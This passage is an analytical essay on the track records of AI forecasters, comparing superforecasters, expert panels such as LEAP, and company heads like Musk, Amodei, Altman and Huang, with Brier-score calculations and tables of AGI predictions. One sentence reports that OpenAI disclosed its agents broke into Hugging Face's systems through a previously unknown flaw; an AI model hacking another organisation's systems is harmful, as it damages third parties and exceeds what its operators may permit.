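The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups did far worse than if they had answered 50% each time. If the four figures from each group are treated as simple yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Lower is better, and answering 50% each time would score 0.25.

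It is hard to say how much of the AI experts' advantage came from knowledge. All four results came out on the side of fast progress, so a person who expected fast progress for bad reasons would have scored well too. Domain experts also expected more than superforecasters did from climate technology, and there their forecasts were further from the truth. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the real figure was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Four AI questions are too few to tell whether AI experts understood something about language models in 2022 that others missed, or whether people who devote their careers to a technology tend to believe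 in it and AI happened to be the one that delivered.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile in a normal distribution.

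Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing changes or to extend the current trend. Many questions favored these rules because they were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

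These results count against the claim that credible forecasts require a research record, because superforecasters chosen for skill at predicting mostly geopolitical events did as well as specialists across the whole set of questions. The results are consistent with the weaker claim that a record in AI is a useful sign of knowing what AI will do next, since the specialists did better on questions about that.

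These results don't show how well business leaders forecast, because the institute did not test founders, chief executives or investors as a group. Superforecasters are a poor proxy for them. Both groups include able people from outside the field, but superforecasters are identified by their accuracy, and boards don't select chief executives on that basis. The public is also a poor proxy, since few of its members are likely to have worked closely with AI researchers, as some business leaders have.

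The tournament also provides little evidence about forecasts for the 2030s. Its short-run questions covered only three years, and accuracy on them had no clear connection with people's beliefs about long-term risk. The institute's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists will be a somewhat longer test. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

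### Forecasts for 2025

By the start of 2025, people who followed AI closely had become much better at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of that year. Most of the forecasters were recruited through the social media posts and newsletter of the publication AI Digest. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

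| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
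| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, which quickly made some of the starting figures out of date. Even so, the median forecaster was almost exactly right on two of the five tests and badly wrong only on Cybench.

The respondents, however, underestimated revenue growth, even though they were more excited about AI than almost any other group. The starting figure for OpenAI was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that the forecast would still have been too low with the correct base of $6.4 billion. Tripling that in a year, the top of the range many respondents used, would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. A chief executive who sees the orders coming in would have had a clear advantage in forecasting revenue.

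The review also gives little evidence for choosing between early and late dates for AGI. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected it by then, but the difference could be luck. Some people who expect AGI late agree that test scores will rise quickly but doubt that the scores measure what matters, so a year of correct forecasts about scores can't show that they are wrong.

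### A panel of 339 experts

To do this sort of checking regularly, Murphy and colleagues launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel. They ask the same people five or six questions about once a month and plan to continue for at least three years. Each question has written rules for deciding the answer. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

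Those three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The organisers looked for the sort of people governments consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading models and staff at well-known think tanks. They put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

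The experts who took part differed from the people invited. Of the participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has paid a lot of attention to AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, and their main results did not change. This adjustment can't show how the laboratory employees who did not respond would have answered, which matters because they may have seen the most unreleased work.

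The median expert expected that by 2030, generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States, up from about 4%, and AI would use 7% of the country's electricity. The public expected less change on most questions.

The four kinds of expert, however, differed little in their forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The industry group is a poor test of whether a research record matters, because many of its members have one. Their median citation count, where counts were available, was 9,100, compared with 7,100 for the computer scientists. The economists and policy staff are a better test because most of them do not build AI systems. As groups, they made much the same forecasts as the people who do.

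All four groups could be wrong, but because their forecasts are similar, their accuracy scores will be similar too, whatever happens. On LEAP's questions, then, working in machine learning does not seem to make a group's forecasts much better or worse than working in economics.

The economists may have formed their views by reading and listening to computer scientists, much as Grundmann's Max relies on Andrew. If so, researchers deserve more credit, because the forecasts depend on their research even though the forecaster need not have done it.

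Experts' forecasts varied far more within each group than between groups, so knowing that a forecaster is a computer scientist does little to help predict her forecasts. Differences between individuals account for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

### The gap between the panel and company leaders

Murphy and colleagues compared the panel with the heads of AI companies, who they say predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Altman said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Musk suggested in December 2024 that AI might surpass all humans by 2027 or 2028. Hassabis's forecast is later than the range Murphy and colleagues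 give. In August 2025 he expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly at the lower end.

These dates don't consistently differ by research record. Amodei has a research record and Altman does not, yet they expect AGI at about the same time. Hassabis, who also has one, expects it later than either. If heads of AI companies are too optimistic, research training evidently does not prevent it, so a lack of research experience can't be the whole reason.

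Forecasts are easiest to compare on employment, because jobs can be counted. The median expert expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. When a user predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied that the estimate was "about right". Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

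For general capabilities, Murphy and colleagues used a question with three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but changes little. They initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

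Critics soon pointed out that panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. One expert might be nearly certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panellist will choose the rapid scenario, and otherwise expect none to choose it. Both might answer 23%, though they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. The institute accepted the point and reworded the result as a prediction of how panellists will vote.

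The critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists could not choose anything slower. One of the researchers replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so someone who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario. That is reasonable, but it means the slow answer covers everything from stagnation to a very capable assistant. The 23% figure is therefore a weak basis for measuring how far the panel's views differ from those of the company leaders.

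In a later survey, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

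The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives this century, multiplying their chances by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

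This definition explains part of the gap between 2050 and the leaders' dates. A system that outperformed most lawyers, programmers and accountants but failed at one office job would not meet it, though Altman might well call that system AGI. Still, the definition can hardly explain the full two decades.

The panel's forecasts have moved closer to the leaders'. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the average forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters had also come to expect faster near-term progress in software than the experts did. They expected AI to complete tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. When the survey opened, the best model could complete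 tasks of an hour and a half. Both groups expected this to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and a model from Anthropic passed three hours before the survey closed.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave broadly similar figures.

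A year later OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis describes how prime numbers are distributed and had been open since 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of computer code long, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it by the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

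The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are a better test than the forecast of 60% by 2040, which is not wrong just because the event came early. For the earlier dates, the question's rules matter a great deal. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP paper, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. Having read the rule, he put the chance for 2027 at 2%.

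He was right to do so. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before the autumn of 2028, so the answer for 2027 will be no, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The answer for 2030 depends on the Clay Institute. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge, and its president, Martin Bridson, says that the prize rules come from "a pre-AI era". The answer also depends on whether five specialists would agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. For the Riemann hypothesis, they may have to consider a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo produced without AI and that mathematicians are still checking.

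If the Clay Institute recognises one of the AI solutions between late 2028 and the end of 2030, the forecasts would score as follows.

| Deadline | Result | Median expert | Brier score | Mayland | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 2030 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2040 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | | 0.13 |

The experts would score slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time. But they judged the mathematics better than their score suggests, since several of those with low forecasts said the two-year rule had made them forecast lower.

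Other forecasts underestimated how soon AI would solve major mathematical problems. In 2026 the institute asked superforecasters whether another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and they gave it a 10% chance, Understanding AI reports. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median date was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the AI had to work independently and have its proof published in a journal. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said he had never expected to live to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved, which an AI had done in October. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), he called the full proof "several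 orders of magnitude more shocking".

People who knew the problems well also made this mistake. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them, and at least one LEAP expert cited the remark as a reason for a low forecast. The president was an authority on how hard the problems were, which is a separate question from how fast AI was improving.

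The heads of AI companies made better forecasts than the panel. In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium problems, and would do so within "a year or year and a half". Reporters later identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, solved it in September 2026, about two months after his window closed. Amodei's company had told the United States government that by 2027 AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics. Murphy and colleagues thought it unclear what that implied for the Millennium problems, but it clearly implied faster progress than the panel expected.

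This is good evidence that the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics, but poor evidence that business leaders forecast well. Hassabis and Amodei are researcher-executives, and Hassabis was describing a project inside his own company. Murphy and colleagues quote nothing from Altman or Musk about the Millennium problems. A prediction of AGI within a few years implies rapid progress in mathematics, but also in nearly everything else, and a proof tests only part of that prediction. Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI because a computer can check a proof line by line. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

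An ordinary listener can learn more from how Mayland reached 40% for 2030, twice the panel's figure. He has no special knowledge of fluid equations. His main reason was Hassabis's statement, and he spent part of his effort judging whether Hassabis was a serious person or exaggerating. Many other panellists with high forecasts cited the same statement, while those with low forecasts generally ignored it or dismissed what companies say. Mayland, an outsider with a good record, did better here by judging an insider's claim on its merits than others did by discounting it. This is a single case, chosen after the event, and a forecaster who trusted every such announcement would often have been wrong.

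### Researchers change their dates

Professional AI forecasters have also revised their dates in both directions. In April 2025 a research group called AI Futures published AI 2027, a scenario based on 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own improvement. At the end of December 2025 the group pushed its dates back to the 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

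Less than a year later, however, on November 19, 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and might set off a runaway loop. The next day, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as saying that the methods behind the proof should work for anything a machine can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI.

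Good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, and there was a lot of new evidence in 2026. Someone who moved from 2034 to 2028 after seeing these results may have reasoned better than someone who had said 2028 all along and never looked at them. But when informed people push their dates back by years one winter and bring them forward the next autumn, their earlier estimates can't have had much solid support. Researchers' recent shift to an early date shows that the events of 2026 surprised them, not that the business leaders who named that date first had good reasons. LEAP's AGI forecasts date from May, before OpenAI or Anthropic had solved any Millennium problem, so the panel's next answers to that question will show how far the same people, given the same definition, have moved.

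## What business leaders' past predictions show

Neither the 2022 tournament nor the expert panel scored business leaders as a group. But founders and chief executives have made public predictions for years, and some of their deadlines have passed. A *track record* is the full set of a person's past checkable predictions, scored against what happened, and few business leaders have one. Listeners instead rely on the predictions they remember, usually the spectacular successes and the embarrassing failures.

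### What a fair track record needs

A fair record must include every checkable prediction a person made, or at least a sample that doesn't favour hits or misses. Each prediction needs a deadline, because without one it can never be counted as wrong. It also needs a definition that doesn't change between the prediction and the scoring.

The scorer must also account for how difficult each prediction was. Someone who predicts every year that computer chips will be faster the next year will nearly always be right without showing any skill. Scorers usually correct for this, as in the 2022 tournament, by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts or the result of a simple rule for the same question.

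### Musk's 43 dated predictions

Greenberg and M. compiled something close to a proper record of Musk's predictions in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, written for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning that Greenberg founded. They searched Musk's posts for words such as "predict" and "will", looked through news stories and interviews, and asked an AI research tool to find more. They left out trivial predictions, any that Musk could easily make true himself, and any whose deadline hadn't passed. They sometimes had to infer the deadline. For example, Musk said in 2012 that China's property crisis would "explode" and that "they can't hide it for much longer", which Greenberg and M. took to mean soon.

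| Subject | Predictions | True on time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla or cars | 17 | 2 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 2 |
| Society | 6 | 2 |
| Neuralink (brain implants) | 2 | 1 |
| The Boring Company (tunnels) | 2 | 0 |
| Twitter/X | 2 | 0 |
| COVID | 2 | 0 |
| AI | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 7 (16%) |

Musk has said how often he means to be right. In 2024 he wrote that he generally aims for the date with a 50% chance, so that half of his predictions will be late and half early. If each of the 43 had been an independent even bet, the chance of seven or fewer hits would be

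P(7 or fewer) = [C(43,0) + C(43,1) + … + C(43,7)] / 2⁴³ ≈ 0.0000045,

where C(43,k) is the number of ways to pick k predictions out of 43. That is between 4 and 5 in a million.

But the predictions were not independent. Seventeen were about cars, and a single engineering problem, such as getting a Tesla to drive itself, could have delayed several of them. If the 43 predictions were equivalent to only 12 independent ones with 2 hits, a forecaster who is right half the time would have a 79 in 4,096 chance, or about 2%, of doing that badly. Musk almost certainly falls short of his 50% target, but the evidence is much weaker than the figure of 4 in a million suggests.

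Greenberg and M. concede that they may have missed some of Musk's successful predictions, since journalists may find his failures more newsworthy. They showed a preliminary version of their work to thousands of people and asked for missing predictions, but this changed the results little. For Musk's success rate to reach 50%, they would have to have missed 29 successful predictions and no failures.

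A low hit rate can reflect the difficulty of the predictions rather than poor judgement. Greenberg and M. compare it to archery, where hitting 16% of shots would be remarkable for someone on a galloping horse aiming at distant drones. Musk often predicts things that no company has done before, and nobody knows how well other people would have done on the same list. But the difficulty doesn't excuse his poor calibration, because someone making such hard predictions should expect most of them to fail and should not say that half will come true.

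Musk is late regularly enough that a listener can correct for it. Giving each of these predictions a 50% chance, as his own account suggests, would have produced a Brier score of 0.25, while giving each 16% would have produced about 0.14 (lower is better). Nobody could have known in advance to use 16%, but it is a reasonable starting point the next time he predicts a date for a car or a rocket.

This discount is much less reliable for AI, because only one of the 43 predictions was about AI. Greenberg and M. filed predictions about self-driving under cars, and self-driving cars depend on AI, so the relevant record is a little longer than that one prediction. But those predictions were about a product that Musk's own engineers were building, and he may have meant some of them as targets. Of the 33 predictions filed under his companies or their industries, 5 came true on time (15%), compared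 with 2 of the other 10 (20%). Ten predictions are too few to tell whether he predicts outside events any better than his own schedules.

### Musk's dates for AI

In July 2020, Musk said that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. He added that this didn't mean everything would "go to hell" by then, only that things would get "unstable or weird", according to The Independent.

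In April 2024 Elon Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Fortune (2024) also reported that he expected AI to be smarter than every human on earth within five years. In the fuller quotation in Marcus, Musk said that the total amount of "sort of sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years. That is a claim about the quantity of computing in the world, and it does not imply that any one machine would be smarter than all humans combined.

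A month later a Google product manager asked Musk online when AGI would arrive, and he replied "Next year", with no "probably". A few weeks before the end of 2025, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported that he thought xAI might reach AGI in 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year and would be "no later than next year". He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031, as ForkLog's *Musk Predicts Optimus Launch and AGI Emergence by 2026* (2026) quotes him.

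On August 31, 2026, Musk made his "anything digital" forecast for the end of 2027 in an online exchange about AI agents that find and exploit security flaws. *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027* (Raj, 2026) quotes the full post, including the words "at a superhuman level", but opens with a paraphrase that sets a lower bar, "anything digital that humans can". Three weeks later, Musk extended the scope and the date, predicting that AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

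The 2020 forecast and the two from 2024 have passed their deadlines, and all three were wrong on any ordinary reading. The two from 2024 are so similar that they should probably count as one.

Marcus's complaint about receding dates fits only the last two years. Between 2020 and 2024, the forecaster's date for AGI moved only from the middle of 2025 to the end of it, so the predicted wait shrank from five years to under two. Since then, the wait has stopped shrinking. It was 20 months in April 2024, between 11 and 23 months in January 2026, and 16 months at the end of August. If a forecaster's date moves back about as fast as time passes, listeners can infer that he thinks AGI is close, but they learn very little about when to expect it.

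### Huang and Altman

Jensen Huang has made fewer AI forecasts than Musk and allowed more time for them. In November 2023 he expected AGI within five years (Hermiston Herald, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years*, 2023). At Stanford the following March, he said that when AGI would arrive depended on how it was defined (Nellis, *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, 2024). If AGI meant passing human tests, he guessed that in five years AI would "do well on every single one" people could think of (full quotation in Verdict, 2024).

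Huang's forecast runs until March 2029 and looks good so far. In March 2026 the researcher François Chollet and his colleagues launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out its own goals. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, described these abilities as being at the frontier of AI research. The best models scored under 1% at the time. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. AI may reach Huang's standard sooner than he predicted. But "every single test" is an awkward standard, because critics can always propose another test.

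Sam Altman's forecasts are harder to score. In September 2025 he said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future", and that the models of 2026 could be "quite surprising" (Fortune (2025)). Those models did surprise people, but he had not said what result would prove him wrong.

Late that year, he gave the German newspaper *Die Welt* a clear deadline, saying he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Fortune). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude arguably fulfills this forecast four years early. The forecast was also easy to get right, because computers have long done things that people can't, and only the words "extraordinarily capable" exclude those earlier achievements.

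Altman thinks he underestimated the pace of AI progress. He told *TIME* in September 2026, in a remark Marcus quotes with some scorn, that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a short path to superintelligence but now thought it might happen. Yet in January 2025 he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to turn its aim towards superintelligence. He may be remembering correctly, since he could have been aiming for superintelligence while expecting it to take a long time, but anyone scoring forecasts should still rely on what people said at the time.

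Successful old predictions can get lost in the same way. Musk now says that Google co-founder Larry Page repeatedly told him about ten years ago that AI would be superhuman at hacking. Raj cites the remark alongside OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. If Musk's memory is right, Page deserves some credit for foresight, but nobody can score a private remark without a date.

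| Speaker | Said in | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, "probably" | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | May 2024 | AGI | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | "Might" be end of 2026; end of 2027 at the latest | Open |
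| Musk | August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk | September 2026 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Huang | November 2023 | AGI | November 2028 | Open |
| Huang | March 2024 | AI does well on every human test | March 2029 | Open, progress fast |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | January 2029 | Open |
| Altman | Late 2025 | Models that do what people cannot | 2030 | Arguably met early |

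Only Musk has missed any of these deadlines. His three misses are a good reason to distrust his dates, but they can't show how well business leaders in general forecast AI. The open forecasts from Musk, Huang and Altman won't settle that question quickly either. They mostly depend on AI improving fast enough over the next two years, so they are likely to be right or wrong together.

### Amodei's forecast about code

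For comparison, Dario Amodei, an AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In the same week Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, put the share at 20% to 30% (Fortune (2025)).

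Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and his score depends on it.

| Whose code | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | Probably missed | Roughly right |
| Everyone's | Missed | Missed |

Six months after the forecast, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade it for the industry as a whole. The chatbot gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with a later figure of 20% to 40% at most businesses.

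In October 2025 the AI safety group Redwood Research doubted that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic (*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, 2025). By January 2026 engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all of their code (Fortune, 2026). Another Fortune article that month judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic but false of code overall (Fortune, 2026). It misstated his deadline as six to nine months, which is longer than the one he gave.

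Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) recounts how its writer marked the anniversary of Amodei's forecast in his calendar because he expected to laugh at it. When the day came, he thought Amodei had been wrong only in making his remarks "too facile".

Krishna was closer about the average company and Amodei about companies that build AI, which in each case was the kind of firm he knew best. Amodei seems to have judged AI's capabilities quite well but badly misjudged how fast other firms would adopt it, as one would expect of someone whose expertise is technical. But he could also see how his own engineers were using unreleased models, so his accuracy about Anthropic doesn't show that his research record helped.

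At the same event, Amodei gave a probability for a forecast about AI, which none of the business leaders in the table did. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer. If he meant 75%, he will score 0.06 if this happens by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

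### Huang's claim that AGI has arrived

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how far away AGI was, suggesting five to twenty years. Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, though he called this definition perhaps "ridiculous". "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

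News reports repeated the claim, but Huang narrowed it considerably later in the conversation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he pointed out that Fridman had said a billion and "didn't say forever". He described an AI agent creating a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use before it went out of business. He called this "possible" but gave no example of its having happened. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". So he thought AI could get lucky with an app but could not do his job, which is what Fridman had asked about.

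Other people were using very different yardsticks at the time. Kahn describes several of them.

| Definition of AGI | Result by spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could build a company worth $1 billion, however briefly (Huang's reading of Fridman) | Achieved, in Huang's view |
| AI matches the median adult in each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition (researchers at Google DeepMind) | Not achieved |
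| AI matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability (a team including Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio) | 57% for GPT-5, the best model they tested |
| AI can generate at least $100 billion in profit (reportedly in OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft) | Not achieved; OpenAI was losing money |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used another definition, which covered almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He thought the field was "70 to 80% there" (R&D World (2026)).

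In 2023, Huang forecast AGI within five years. Going by what he said in 2026, the forecast counts as a success in less than half that time, but it remains open under DeepMind's definition. Scorers shouldn't be choosing a standard now. The fairest one is the standard Huang gave in March 2024, four months after the forecast, when he talked about passing tests.

Sceptics can also choose standards that favour their view. At the end of 2024, Marcus set ten challenges for AI, and by September 2026 he counted roughly zero successes. He admits that only exceptional people could meet some of them, such as writing a Pulitzer-worthy novel. That is far too hard a test of whether AI matches most people, but it is a fair test of Musk's forecast for 2025, which was that AI would be smarter than *any* one human.

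### Late forecasts and wrong ones

Critics often answer a new prediction with a list of old ones that failed. One such list, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), contains 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Musk has the most, with six, several of them about self-driving cars. Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg have two each.

A list of failed predictions can't show how often someone was right, because it leaves out the correct ones. Six misses would mean Musk was right 25% of the time if he made eight checkable predictions about AI and automation, but 90% of the time if he made sixty. Such a list also favours people who say little or avoid dates, so Altman may appear less often than Musk partly because he is vaguer.

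Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. One was by Rodney Brooks, who had expected the era of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, to end by 2020. The count is lopsided partly because such lists collect predictions that missed a deadline, and a forecast that something will take until 2050 can be badly wrong without missing one. For example, Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. He was off by 24 years, but his forecast would never qualify for this list.

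A late forecast can also be right about direction. Tesla did deliver its Cybertruck, more than two years after Musk said it would. Waiting longer doesn't correct an error about direction. Huang gave Fridman an example of such an error by researchers, who had predicted that AI would make radiologists unnecessary. He said they were right that computers would become better than people at reading scans. The number of radiologists grew anyway, because hospitals could treat more patients. Huang expects the same to happen with Nvidia's software engineers, and anyone will be able to check whether it does.

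For AI as a whole, a missed date looks less damning when compared with other forecasts from the time. Musk's 2020 forecast was for mid-2025, while the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the latest large one at the time, gave a date of about 2061. The two claims are not identical, but the midpoint between the dates is 2043, so if machines overtake people before then, Musk's failed forecast will have been closer than the researchers'. The expert panel's figures imply roughly a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2043.

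Even if Musk's date turns out to be closer than the experts', that will be only modest evidence of skill. He has also said "soon" about cars, tunnels and Mars, and someone who says that about every technology will beat the experts whenever a technology arrives earlier than they expected.

### How well executives judge their own uncertainty

The best evidence on whether executives share a general weakness as forecasters, which individual cases can't show, comes from finance. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked each one what return to expect over the next year from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They also asked for a low figure that the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it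 had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

If the executives had been well calibrated, the actual return would have fallen between their two figures 80% of the time. It did so in about 36% of 13,346 forecasts. Their ranges were on average 14.5 percentage points wide, while the corresponding range of actual returns since 1950 was 42.2 points. Their central forecasts had no significant relation to the market's subsequent returns.

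The market finished below the executives' low figure 30.5% of the time and above their high figure 33.2% of the time, so excessive optimism alone does not explain their errors. They did worst when markets were volatile, which is when they most needed wide ranges. Poor arithmetic does not explain their narrow ranges either. Ben-David and colleagues asked them how many years a dollar that doubled every year would take to become a million, and those who guessed badly had ranges about as narrow as everyone else's.

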